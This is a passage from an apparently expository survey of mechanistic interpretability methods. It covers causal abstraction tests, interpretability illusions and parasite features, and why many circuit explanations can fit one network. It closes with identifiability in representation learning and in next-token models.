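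The first audit covered ten deliberately chosen papers, coded by one person, so its counts are weak evidence of how common the practice is. In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers. They again found no dedicated sections, and between 19 and 26 papers relied on a performance measure, depending on how the coders' disagreements were resolved. But the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, which would rarely reveal a section in the main text. They also agreed only weakly about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The evidence that papers omit these sections therefore comes mainly from the first ten.

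Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors might copy standard lists of assumptions without thinking about them, and want guidance that helps reviewers recognise when this has happened. For causal abstraction, they list two assumptions: that the match between network and algorithm survives interventions, and that the search found a genuine alignment instead of a statistical artefact. They warn that a high IIA cannot establish the second, because the search may have learned a spurious alignment. Their list leaves out the class of maps, although the choice of class can decide whether a match exists.

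## False features that pass the test even with linear maps

Allowing only linear maps rules out the construction that makes every network implement every algorithm, but spurious features can still pass the test. In a network with three hidden neurons, a simple rotation produces a variable that passes every interchange intervention, although on the most natural reading the network never uses it.

### A copy through a silent neuron

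The network comes from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023). It turns an input x into the hidden activations (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The output seems to come entirely from h₃. The neuron h₁ also holds x, but it has no outgoing weight, so it cannot affect the output. The neuron h₂ has an outgoing weight of 2, but it is 0 on every input. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ disconnected and h₂ dormant.

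An algorithm for this task stores x in one variable and then outputs it. We look for that variable using 1 as the base and 5 as the source.

| What we copy from the source | Hidden activations afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₁ | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| The value along h₁ + h₂ | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The last swap raises h₁ + h₂ from 1 to 5 but leaves h₁ − h₂ at 1, so h₁ becomes 3 and h₂ becomes 2. The difference between the two inputs comes from the disconnected neuron, h₁. Half of it ends up on the dormant neuron, h₂, whose outgoing weight of 2 restores its full size. For any input x and source x′, the swap changes the activations to ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x), and the output is x′. The direction h₁ + h₂ therefore has an IIA of 100%, just like h₃.

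Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the swap activates a dormant pathway and the experimenter mistakes it for the one the network uses. They also point out that in this small network the distinction between the true variable and the illusory one depends on the coordinates. If we rotate the hidden layer so that one axis lies along h₁ + h₂, that axis carries the input to the output. A second axis is disconnected, meaning it varies with the input but does not affect the output. The third is dormant, meaning it is always 0 but could affect the output. In these coordinates, h₃ is a mixture of the disconnected axis and the dormant one, as h₁ + h₂ was in the original coordinates. So h₃ is the true variable only if the neurons are the right axes, and without a non-linearity in the layer there is no reason to think they are.

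### The same pattern in GPT-2

A transformer's architecture limits such redescriptions. Making an illusory direction in an MLP look genuine would require mixing the MLP's activations with those of other components, such as the residual stream.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, where the answer depends on whether the repeated name came first or second. Wang and colleagues had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 add this information to the residual stream, that heads in later layers read it, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find two directions for the name's position, one in the space of that MLP's 3,072 hidden neurons and one in the residual stream just after layer 8. They split each direction into a part that the relevant later components read and a part that doesn't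 affect them. The MLP's output matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions don't affect its output.

| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All of the MLP's hidden neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of it that later components read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
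| The part of it that later components read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The middle column shows what share of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one the patch removed. At 100%, the model has no preference on average. The MLP direction removed nearly half of the preference, but most of this effect depended on the part of the direction that the output matrix ignores. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect without its ignored part, and was also similar to the direction the later heads are most sensitive to. Makelov and colleagues therefore consider it genuine.

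In their most telling control, they gave the MLP random weights, and DAS found a direction with a larger effect than the original. The effect thus seems to depend on the MLP's location between heads that write the name's position and heads that read it, not on what the MLP has learned. They expect any MLP in such a location to contain a similar direction.

Hase and colleagues found that ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing an MLP's output matrix, works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. The illusion may also explain this result. Makelov and colleagues made GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by patching one MLP direction, and the effect again disappeared when they removed the ignored part of the direction. In many layers, such patches are close to ROME edits, so ROME may also work through a silent pathway.

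### Whether using such directions is a fault

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), DAS developers Wu, Geiger and colleagues dispute the word "illusion". They argue that inputs make activations vary in many directions, which can include directions that the next layer ignores. A genuine variable spread over several neurons can therefore have a large component that the next layer ignores.

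To show that the test can reject a correct answer, Wu and colleagues applied it to h₃ in the three-neuron network. The part of the direction (0, 0, 1) that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculated that with 1 as the base and 5 as the source, patching along this part gives 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80% of the effect. But the patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and this one is shorter. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling it to make the loss larger, but rescaling removes the loss, and the output is 5 again. The test still fails, because it also finds no illusion in h₁ + h₂. Only the direction (0, 2, 1) affects the output, so the part of h₁ + h₂ that affects it also points that way, and patching along that part gives 5 too.

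Wu and colleagues also compare the network to the computation x − x + x, which copies its input in two ways. The comparison is exact, since

2h₂ + h₃ = (h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂) + h₃,

and each of the three terms equals x on every input. Replacing either the first or the last term changes the output in full. On this view, DAS has discovered a second copy of the variable, whose effect another term normally cancels.

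Makelov and colleagues consider the same reading of GPT-2's MLP, in which two signals about the name's position cancel each other. They find it unlikely because strong features that cancel almost exactly are probably rare, and because DAS also found a direction when the MLP's weights were random. The second reason is hard to answer, because if DAS can find a direction in an MLP that has learned nothing, finding one in the trained MLP is poor evidence that training put a variable there.

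The reply is more persuasive about the strength of the original evidence. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the answers, which Wu and colleagues regard as a null result. They note that the other measure, the share of the preference for the right name that a patch removes, can be high even when behaviour hardly changes. A patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes half of the preference. Makelov and colleagues had defended that measure by arguing that several components carry the signal together, so one of them can matter without changing the answer by itself. In the experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that this matches the network to an algorithm that merely returns the source's answer.

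### Joining two unrelated directions

Two years later, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a stronger version of the problem, in which false features score highly even on inputs not used in training. The paper starts with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, and adds one neuron that records whether the subject is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so the model's behaviour stays the same. But a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb's number can make gender appear to determine whether the verb is singular or plural.

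A parasite feature needs a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs into two groups, and a steering direction, which controls the output. The network itself need not connect them. Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can join them under three conditions:

1. Pushing the activations far enough along the steering direction gives the output that the algorithm would give if its variable were true, and pushing them far enough the other way gives the output for false.
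2. The two groups of inputs lie on opposite sides of the discriminative direction, with a margin between them.
3. The directions are not parallel, and each group is compact enough compared with the distance between the groups and the distance of the activations from the steering thresholds.

The proof also needs the network to agree with the algorithm when nobody intervenes, since copying a value from the base itself changes nothing.

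A simple example of the construction uses two activations, c and s, in a model that adds two-digit numbers. The activation c is near 1 if the ones digits produce a carry and near −1 if they do not, while s is 0 on all inputs. If an intervention raises s above 1, the model answers as though there were a carry, and if an intervention lowers s below −1, it answers as though there were none. When s is between −1 and 1, the model gets the right answer by other means.

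We use the new coordinates c and s − c. For 27 + 64, which has a carry, the activations (1, 0) become (1, −1). For 18 + 11, which has no carry, (−1, 0) becomes (−1, 1). Copying the first coordinate from 18 + 11 into the run on 27 + 64 gives (−1, −1), which converts back to c = −1 and s = −2. The answer falls from 91 to 81, as the carry algorithm requires. The swap keeps s − c fixed, so s changes by the same amount as c. If c varies by at most 0.2 among sums with a carry, a swap between two such sums changes s by at most 0.2 and doesn't change the answer.

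Using s − 3c instead of s − c would move s three times as far. The third condition guarantees that some multiple moves s far enough for swaps between groups without moving it too far for swaps within a group. A rotation cannot amplify the movement like this. In the example, the best rotation would lower s only to −1, which does not pass the threshold. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations, but it requires the groups to be farther apart.

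They regard the illusion in the three-neuron network as a special case. In general, the discriminative direction may hold information that the model uses for other tasks, and the steering direction may be active on other inputs.

### Gender, carries and sentiment

Both experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. The maps rotate the whole activation space and then apply an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates. The experimenter then swaps one of those two coordinates.

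For Pythia-1B, Sutter and colleagues invented a rule that no competent speaker follows, in which "The man next to the counter" takes "is" and "The woman next to the counter" takes "are". They trained a map on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 others. Swapping the learned coordinate at the subject strongly shifted the model's preference between singular and plural verbs, more than a swap with a rotation did.

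Restricting the map to a rotation sometimes did little to prevent false features. In GPT-2 Medium, the best rotation multiplied the odds of the requested verb by about 13, slightly more than the more flexible map did. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best rotation multiplied the odds by about 8 and the more flexible map by about 17.

The addition experiment matters more in practice because the carry is a variable that researchers have seriously proposed. The benchmark *MIB* had found that rotations rarely locate the carry in Llama 3.1 8B. The more flexible map seemed to locate it, but Sutter and colleagues then trained maps that used the carry to change the answer by other amounts, from 1 to 9, and each of these worked at least 96.6% of the time. No sensible method of addition has a carry that adds 7, so success with a carry that adds 10 is weak evidence that the model uses one.

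They also made the topic of a sentence control its sentiment. When Llama 3.1 8B read "The concert was impressive and rewarding", copying in the learned coordinate from a sentence about food made it favour "negative". Across sentences, the swap raised the probability of the requested answer relative to the other by a factor of about 37. The test sentences used nouns and adjectives absent from the training sentences, so new vocabulary is not enough to expose a parasite feature, since it can leave both directions intact.

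### Landscapes and ablation

A high score could still come from a genuine variable that rotations cannot isolate. To distinguish the two cases, Sutter and colleagues plotted how the output changes across the plane of the two learned coordinates. For each point, they took a random test prompt, moved its activations there, and recorded the change in output. They also marked where the prompts lie without any intervention.

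For a genuine variable, each group of prompts should lie in the region that produces its own output. Ordinary subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B fit this pattern. But in the plots for gender and the carry, the two groups lay apart along one diagonal, in a region where the output did not change, while the output changed along the other diagonal.

In the worked example, moving the activations for a sum with a carry to where the sums without a carry lie likewise has no effect. Copying both c and s from 18 + 11 gives (−1, 0), and the answer stays at 91. The one-coordinate swap works only because it moves the activations somewhere other than where the sums without a carry lie.

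For addition, Sutter and colleagues also removed the plane by setting the activations in it to zero. Llama's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes in the same layer left accuracy at 99.12% on average, with a variation of 0.13 points. So the plane is enough to control the answer, but the model adds almost as accurately without it. They caution that language models can compensate for missing components, so a small drop does not prove that the model ignores the plane. They could not run this check for gender because the model does not follow the invented rule.

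The authors also have no exact definition of what makes two directions causally unrelated. Gender and verb number are unrelated in English, so that case is clear. A carry and an increase of 10 are closely related, so the judgment in that case depends on the landscape, the ablation and the maps for other amounts. That judgment applies only to the feature the map found, and Llama may still represent a carry in some other way, perhaps non-linearly.

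### Activations that no input produces

Many of these interventions create activations that the network would not produce on its own. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) report in *Whose Effect Is It?* that Grant and colleagues divide such cases into harmless ones, in which the unusual part does not affect behaviour, and pernicious ones, which activate hidden pathways and produce normally dormant behaviour. Sutter and colleagues place parasite features in the pernicious group.

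Distance from the natural activations is nevertheless a poor guide to whether a feature is false. In the three-neuron network, natural states all have the form (x, 0, x), and both successful swaps produce states outside this set. Patching h₃ gives (1, 0, 5), which is 2.83 from the nearest natural state. Patching h₁ + h₂, the supposed illusion, gives (3, 2, 1), which is closer, at 2.45. Parasite features can be even harder to notice because the steering direction may be active on ordinary inputs. A swap may then produce activations that the model often has on other inputs, but not on this one.

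### How training exaggerates an effect

Another oddity in the GPT-2 results is that the residual-stream direction Makelov and colleagues consider genuine removed 141% of the preference, while copying the whole stream removed only 124%. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that such excesses are common. On CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as copying the whole state.

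Let Δ be the difference between the source's and the base's activations, and let w be the gradient of the output score, which gives the score's sensitivity to each activation. For small changes, copying the whole state changes the score by w · Δ. Copying only the value along a direction d of length 1 changes it by

(w · d)(d · Δ).

If we split the space into perpendicular directions, their effects add up to the total effect, w · Δ. One direction's effect can therefore exceed the total only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign.

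For example, let Δ be (1, 0) and w be (1, 1). Copying the whole state changes the score by 1. Copying only the value along the direction halfway between Δ and w, about (0.92, 0.38), changes it by 1.21, and copying only the value along the perpendicular direction changes it by −0.21. The first direction has a larger effect than the whole state because the swap raises the second activation by 0.35, although the source and the base have the same value there, so the larger effect is not evidence that this direction isolates the variable better.

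Copying along a single direction can have up to ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of copying the whole state, where θ is the angle between Δ and w. In tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of about 80 degrees just before the output, which gives a factor of about 3.3. In the pure form of the illusion, at 90 degrees, copying the whole state does nothing, but copying along the direction halfway between Δ and w still has an effect.

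Researchers usually train DAS with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the source's answer and so favours directions with exaggerated effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared it with a squared error whose target was the effect of replacing the whole input, using 90 tasks and 14 models of up to 32 billion parameters. Just before the output, copying the whole state has exactly the target effect. DAS with cross-entropy exceeded the target in 1,103 of 1,168 cases, and each model's median effect was between 1.6 and 3.0 times the target. With the squared error, DAS typically came within 3% of the target.

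Deeper in the network, DAS can find an effect at places that contribute almost nothing. In a film review containing the word "cherished", copying the whole state at that word in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B had 9% of the effect of replacing the whole input. Copying only the direction that DAS learned there had 86%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held the model's attention patterns fixed, the direction's effect fell to 9%, so nearly all of the excess came from changes in attention. Across six small models, the DAS direction had a larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places.

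IIA shows only some of this exaggeration, because it measures whether the answer changes and not by how much. Still, DAS also had significantly higher accuracy than copying the whole state at 8,800 of those 16,489 places.

The comparison is fair only if the intervention is supposed to produce the source's own answer. In many *MIB* tasks, the patched model should take one property from the source and keep the others from the base. Copying the whole state fails in these tasks because it also replaces the properties that should stay, so DAS's higher scores in that benchmark are not a sign of exaggeration.

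### What a high score under linear maps establishes

A high IIA shows that, on inputs like those tested, an experimenter can use the map to control the network as the algorithm predicts. That may be enough for someone who wants to steer a model, and Geiger, Harding and Icard would count a perfect match as implementation. But a high IIA does not show that the network computes the variable when nobody intervenes, or that its normal answers depend on that variable. Restricting the search to rotations makes parasite features harder to construct but does not exclude them.

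Researchers have proposed several checks for this missing evidence. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, through which all information at a position must pass, and then tracing which components write to the direction and which read it. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of copying the whole state alongside every learned effect, and repeating the measurement with attention held fixed. If copying the whole state at some place has no effect, they would not treat a learned effect there as evidence that the network uses that place. This comparison should show that the gender feature is false, since Pythia predicts a singular verb after both "the man" and "the woman". Another control, suggested by Sutter and colleagues' addition experiment, is to train the same kind of map to produce an absurd effect and see whether it succeeds equally well.

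None of these checks identifies the true variable in the three-neuron network. Copying the whole state gives 5, the same as patching h₃ or h₁ + h₂. Setting both h₁ and h₂ to zero leaves the output unchanged. In the rotated coordinates, the disconnected and dormant axes span a plane that contains h₃, and setting the activations in that plane to zero also leaves the output unchanged. This test therefore gives no more reason to reject h₁ + h₂ than to reject h₃. We can prefer one direction over the other only by deciding beforehand which axes are real.

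## Whether one network has one correct algorithm

In the three-neuron network, two directions each passed the tests for being the location of the same variable. More than one whole algorithm can also pass the same tests as an explanation of one network. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions allow only one value for each of its parameters. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to explanations of neural networks. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets fixed criteria for a fixed behaviour. This is a separate question from whether data determine the hidden factors that produced them.

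A causal abstraction explanation consists of an algorithm and the location of each of its variables in the network. The explanation may not be unique, because two different algorithms could fit the network or one algorithm could fit in two different places.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to check every candidate. One has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

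They first searched by location, running every possible circuit (a subset of the neurons and connections) as a network of its own and keeping those that always gave the right answer. Then they went through each of these circuits layer by layer. For each neuron, they looked for a threshold that divides its activations into 0 and 1, and a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that computes the same values from those of the previous layer. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in all.

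They also searched in the other direction, starting from an algorithm written as a formula of logic gates and trying to match its intermediate values to neurons or groups of neurons. They kept the mappings with an IIA of 100% and discarded redundant ones. Although they tested only two candidate algorithms, 159 mappings remained, including some for each. This network was an extreme case. In later experiments, networks trained on a single gate averaged about ten perfect mappings, covering 2.7 algorithms.

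The mappings use the neurons as they are, without a rotation or non-linear map. Allowing only the identity as an alignment map prevents the theorem about unrestricted maps from applying, but it does not make the algorithm unique.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search by location and from 8 to 3,700 in the search by algorithm. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation.

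### How much the explanations differ

For another XOR network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues listed all 24 interpretations of one circuit. The listed thresholds show that each neuron in the first hidden layer is most active when both inputs are off, less active when one is on, and least active when both are on. Interpreting the neuron as a binary variable requires merging the middle level with one of the others. With a low threshold, the neuron computes NAND, which is 1 unless both inputs are on, and with a high threshold it computes NOR, which is 1 only when both are off. A single three-valued variable that counts the inputs that are on would describe the neuron without forcing this choice.

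The 24 interpretations use only six sets of thresholds, with four interpretations per set. The four in each set differ only in what a gate would do with combinations of values it never receives in a normal run. For example, a later neuron computes "NAND or NOR" in one interpretation and copies NAND in another. These gates disagree only when NOR is 1 and NAND is 0, which never happens normally because NAND is also 1 when both inputs are off. An interchange intervention can create this combination by copying the NAND neuron's value from a run with both inputs on into a run with both off. The search by location did not include such tests, which helps explain why its counts are so much larger.

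Some of the algorithms that passed the intervention test were also closely related. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four had perfect mappings in this network. Two of these, "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)", use the same neurons and differ only in which value is labelled 1. Treating these two as the same algorithm still leaves some ambiguity, because "at least one" could map to either of two neurons.

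### From toy networks to language models

Several features of these networks could inflate the counts. The network has six hidden neurons, though two are enough for XOR. The variables are restricted to binary values. There are also only four possible inputs, which gives 16 pairs of base and source for each variable, and four of those pairs copy an input's own value back into itself. Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a gate, so a perfect fit need not reflect anything the network learned.

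To test the effect of spare capacity, they trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer to compute up to six gates at once. The number of explanations fell significantly as they added gates up to four, then did not change significantly. Language models perform many tasks with the same components, so they may have fewer explanations per component than the toy networks suggest. But they also have far more components to combine, and the experiment cannot show which effect is stronger.

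Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones in the MNIST dataset. Its first hidden layers have 128 neurons each, and its last ones have three. They found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last part alone. Combining any of these with the complete first part gives a perfect circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least 3,209. This extends the result to real images, but the circuits they counted are in a part about as small as the XOR network.

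Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for different circuits that perform the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, trained an on-off switch for each connection between GPT-2's components, with a penalty for reusing connections from circuits they had already found. For indirect object identification, they found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that shared only 96. With all connections outside the circuit set to zero, each still scored the right name above the wrong one every time. In a set of 20 circuits with an average accuracy of 99.6%, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit. However, the search rewards right answers, so a circuit may solve the task in a way that the intact model does not.

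Circuits with different connections may carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that involves copying a word from earlier in the text, varying how common the words were. In the largest model, even two circuits extracted using words of similar frequency shared only about 38% of their combined connections. But connections found only in the circuits for one frequency range helped almost as much with words from other ranges. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the extraction method samples from a class of interchangeable circuits.

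*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) found less agreement. Mahale extracted circuits for indirect object identification from GPT-2 small, using 7,561 combinations of published settings. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its connections. The circuits also tended to be right on different examples, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement. Many of the smaller circuits hardly performed better than guessing, so the low agreement is weaker evidence of rival explanations than it would be if all the circuits solved the task. But the corrected agreement stayed below 0.05 even for the largest circuits, which were right about 95% of the time.

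Interventions on single neurons show a similar redundancy. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave three small language models two-step questions. In one riddle, the intermediate step is Simba, the hero of *The Lion King*, and the answer is Scar, the villain. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question about the intermediate step. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed the preference.

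This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only modestly preferred the right answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where its preference was stronger. Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results. If the pattern holds, part of the redundancy may arise because uncertain answers are easy to change, and the model need not contain two copies of an algorithm.

### Rival algorithms at different levels of detail

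Explanations can also appear to conflict because they give different amounts of detail. A well-known example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. With 12 numbers, 5 + 9 gives 2. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two algorithms that networks learn for this task. Both place the numbers around a circle, so 5 is at 150 degrees and 9 is at 270. The clock algorithm adds the angles to get 420 degrees, which is equivalent to 60, the position of 2. The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies at an angle of 210 degrees, and finds the answer at twice that angle. The clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs, while the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute.

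A single network can contain both. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the two are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. In both, a neuron responds to a group of possible answers that includes the right one. Different neurons group the answers differently, so the right answer gets the most support overall. They compare this to the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies, for example, that 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

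The two algorithms still differ in their intermediate steps. The clock's combined point always lies on the circle. The pizza's midpoint lies halfway between the circle and the centre for 5 and 9, and at the centre for 3 and 9, where it has no direction. A researcher can explain how the network narrows down the answer without choosing between the algorithms, but has to choose one to explain how the network combines its inputs.

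Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend looking for the level at which an explanation is stable, since an algorithm can persist through training while the components that carry it out change. But a more stable explanation can be less informative. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent but hardly differed between tasks, while circuits made of neurons were specific to a task but inconsistent.

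### Comparing mechanisms without naming the algorithm

If a network has many valid explanations, comparing one explanation of each of two networks may reveal little about whether they work the same way. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, instead compare sets of networks. They call two explanations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test, called Congruity, does not require anyone to say what the algorithm is:

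1. Take two networks that perform the same task, and find components of each that do not affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Alter those components to produce variants, which should still use the original network's algorithm.
3. Measure how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's, and the reverse.
4. Check whether each network is closer to its own variant than to the other network.

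The score is 0 if a network is always closer to its own variant, and 1 if it is closer only half the time, in which case the two networks cannot be distinguished by their activations.

Sun and Toneva tested this on transformers that decide whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. On indirect object identification, the average scores were 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

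Researchers using the method must still choose a level of description. Sun and Toneva define equivalence relative to a set of variables and a class of alignment maps, because if every map were allowed, an explanation that only relates inputs to outputs would fit any circuit. For the language models, they also relied on circuits from earlier work to decide which components they could safely alter. If a model has several circuits with little overlap, as Chen and colleagues found, researchers who start from different circuits could alter different components.

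### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation only has to predict a network's behaviour or help someone control it. Physicists likewise use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. The developers of DAS used a similar argument as part of their defence against the charge that it produces illusions.

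The comparison with physics holds only for explanations that agree on every prediction. The explanations of the XOR circuit agree on normal runs but not on what happens after certain swaps. Where an ability is located also matters to anyone who wants to remove it. Chen and colleagues found three connections in GPT-2 that identify the right name 86.7% of the time on their own. Removing any one of them from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. A researcher who tested the connections one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

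Those who want a unique explanation can adopt stricter criteria. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, preferring the simplest explanation was not enough to single one out, and they doubt that one extra node should disqualify an otherwise good explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to give causal reasons for anything it leaves out. An explanation can have perfect IIA without meeting these requirements, as parasite features show.

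An account of a network can also be judged by whether it yields a short proof that the network reaches a certain accuracy. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies this test to networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, a task that includes modular addition as a special case. Earlier accounts left much of these networks' internal structure unexplained. The paper unifies and extends them, then tests the new account by deriving such proofs from it. The proofs supported the account for a large fraction of the networks, and many of the networks for which the method failed did not fit the account.

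## Which changes of representation preserve causal meaning

Researchers in representation learning have long studied a similar question to the one Méloux and colleagues ask about networks, but about data. They assume that a few hidden factors, such as an object's position and colour, produce each observation, such as an image, and they ask whether the observations determine those factors. Some ambiguity always remains, because the images are the same whether position or colour is listed first, and whether position is measured in metres or feet. Factors are therefore identifiable *up to* a class of transformations, which means that any two sets of factors that fit the observations equally well differ only by a transformation in that class. Joshi and colleagues stress that such a result establishes a class of explanations that fit the evidence, but not which of them is true.

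How much the data determine about a true basis depends on which changes of representation count as preserving causal meaning. If only reorderings and changes of scale count, the data determine the axes, but if rotations also count, the data determine only the space that the axes span.

### Recovering the factors behind data

Rotations are hard to exclude. Two independent factors with standard normal (Gaussian) distributions have the joint density

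p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the origin. A rotation preserves this distance, so the rotated factors have the same density and are independent too. If some process turns the original factors into images, a second process can undo the rotation first and then produce the same images from the rotated factors. No number of images could show which pair is the real one.

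Non-Gaussian distributions can remove this ambiguity if the observations are weighted sums of the factors. For example, two independent factors spread evenly between −1 and 1 fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, where the second coordinate must be near 0 when the first is near its maximum. This makes the rotated coordinates dependent, so they can be distinguished from the original factors. Linear independent component analysis (ICA) uses such dependence to recover non-Gaussian factors.

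This no longer works when the observations can be any function of the factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved it by constructing false factors for any set of independent, continuous ones:

1. Replace each factor's value with the share of its distribution that lies below that value. The results are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
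2. Convert each result into the value of a standard normal variable with the same share below it.
3. Rotate, so that every new coordinate depends on every old one.
4. Undo the second step, then the first.

Suppose two independent factors are each spread evenly between 0 and 1. Converting each factor to a standard normal value turns the point (0.9, 0.5) into (1.28, 0). The rotation with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) turns this into (0.77, −1.03), and reversing the conversion gives the false factors (0.78, 0.15). The same procedure leaves (0.5, 0.5) unchanged, so changing only the first true factor from 0.9 to 0.5 changes both false ones. Yet the false factors are also independent and fill the same square evenly, so they explain the observations equally well.

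Real data may have structure that a suitable method could exploit, so the theorem does not make the task hopeless in practice. But Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods meant to separate factors without labels, and the random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the method. They found no way to pick out the good models without looking at the true factors.

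Additional information can restore identifiability. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) explains that several methods assume the factors are independent once we know some observed variable, such as a class label or the recent past of a time series. Suppose each image is labeled "day" or "night". Both factors have variance 1 by day, but the first has variance 4 at night. We can't detect the rotation above from the day images. At night, the rotated factors have covariance 0.6 × (−0.8) × 4 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 1 = −1.44, so they are no longer independent and we can reject them. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem et al., 2019) builds this assumption into the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a few random variables and reconstructs it. Depending on the conditions, methods of this kind recover the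 factors up to a linear map or simpler changes.

For a language model, nobody has a list of the true factors behind text, so Joshi and colleagues suggest asking which differences the available experiments can reveal. One can also compare two networks with the same behaviour without referring to true factors in the world.

### What next-token probabilities determine

A language model's last step takes the final activation vector f(x) for a text x and a stored vector g(y) for each possible next token y. The probability of y is

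p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. The activations affect the probabilities only through dot products. For any invertible matrix A, we can replace f(x) with Af(x) and g(y) with A⁻ᵀg(y), the inverse transpose of A times g(y), because

(Af(x))·(A⁻ᵀg(y)) = f(x)ᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀg(y) = f(x)·g(y).

For example, let f(x) be (1, 2) and g(y) be (3, 1), which gives a score of 5. If A turns (a, b) into (a + b, b), the activations f(x) become (3, 2). The inverse transpose of A turns (a, b) into (a, b − a), so the token's vector g(y) becomes (3, −2), and the score is still 9 − 4 = 5.

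Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that under one condition this is the only freedom in f. Their argument uses the log-odds between two tokens,

log p(y | x) − log p(y′ | x) = (g(y) − g(y′))·f(x).

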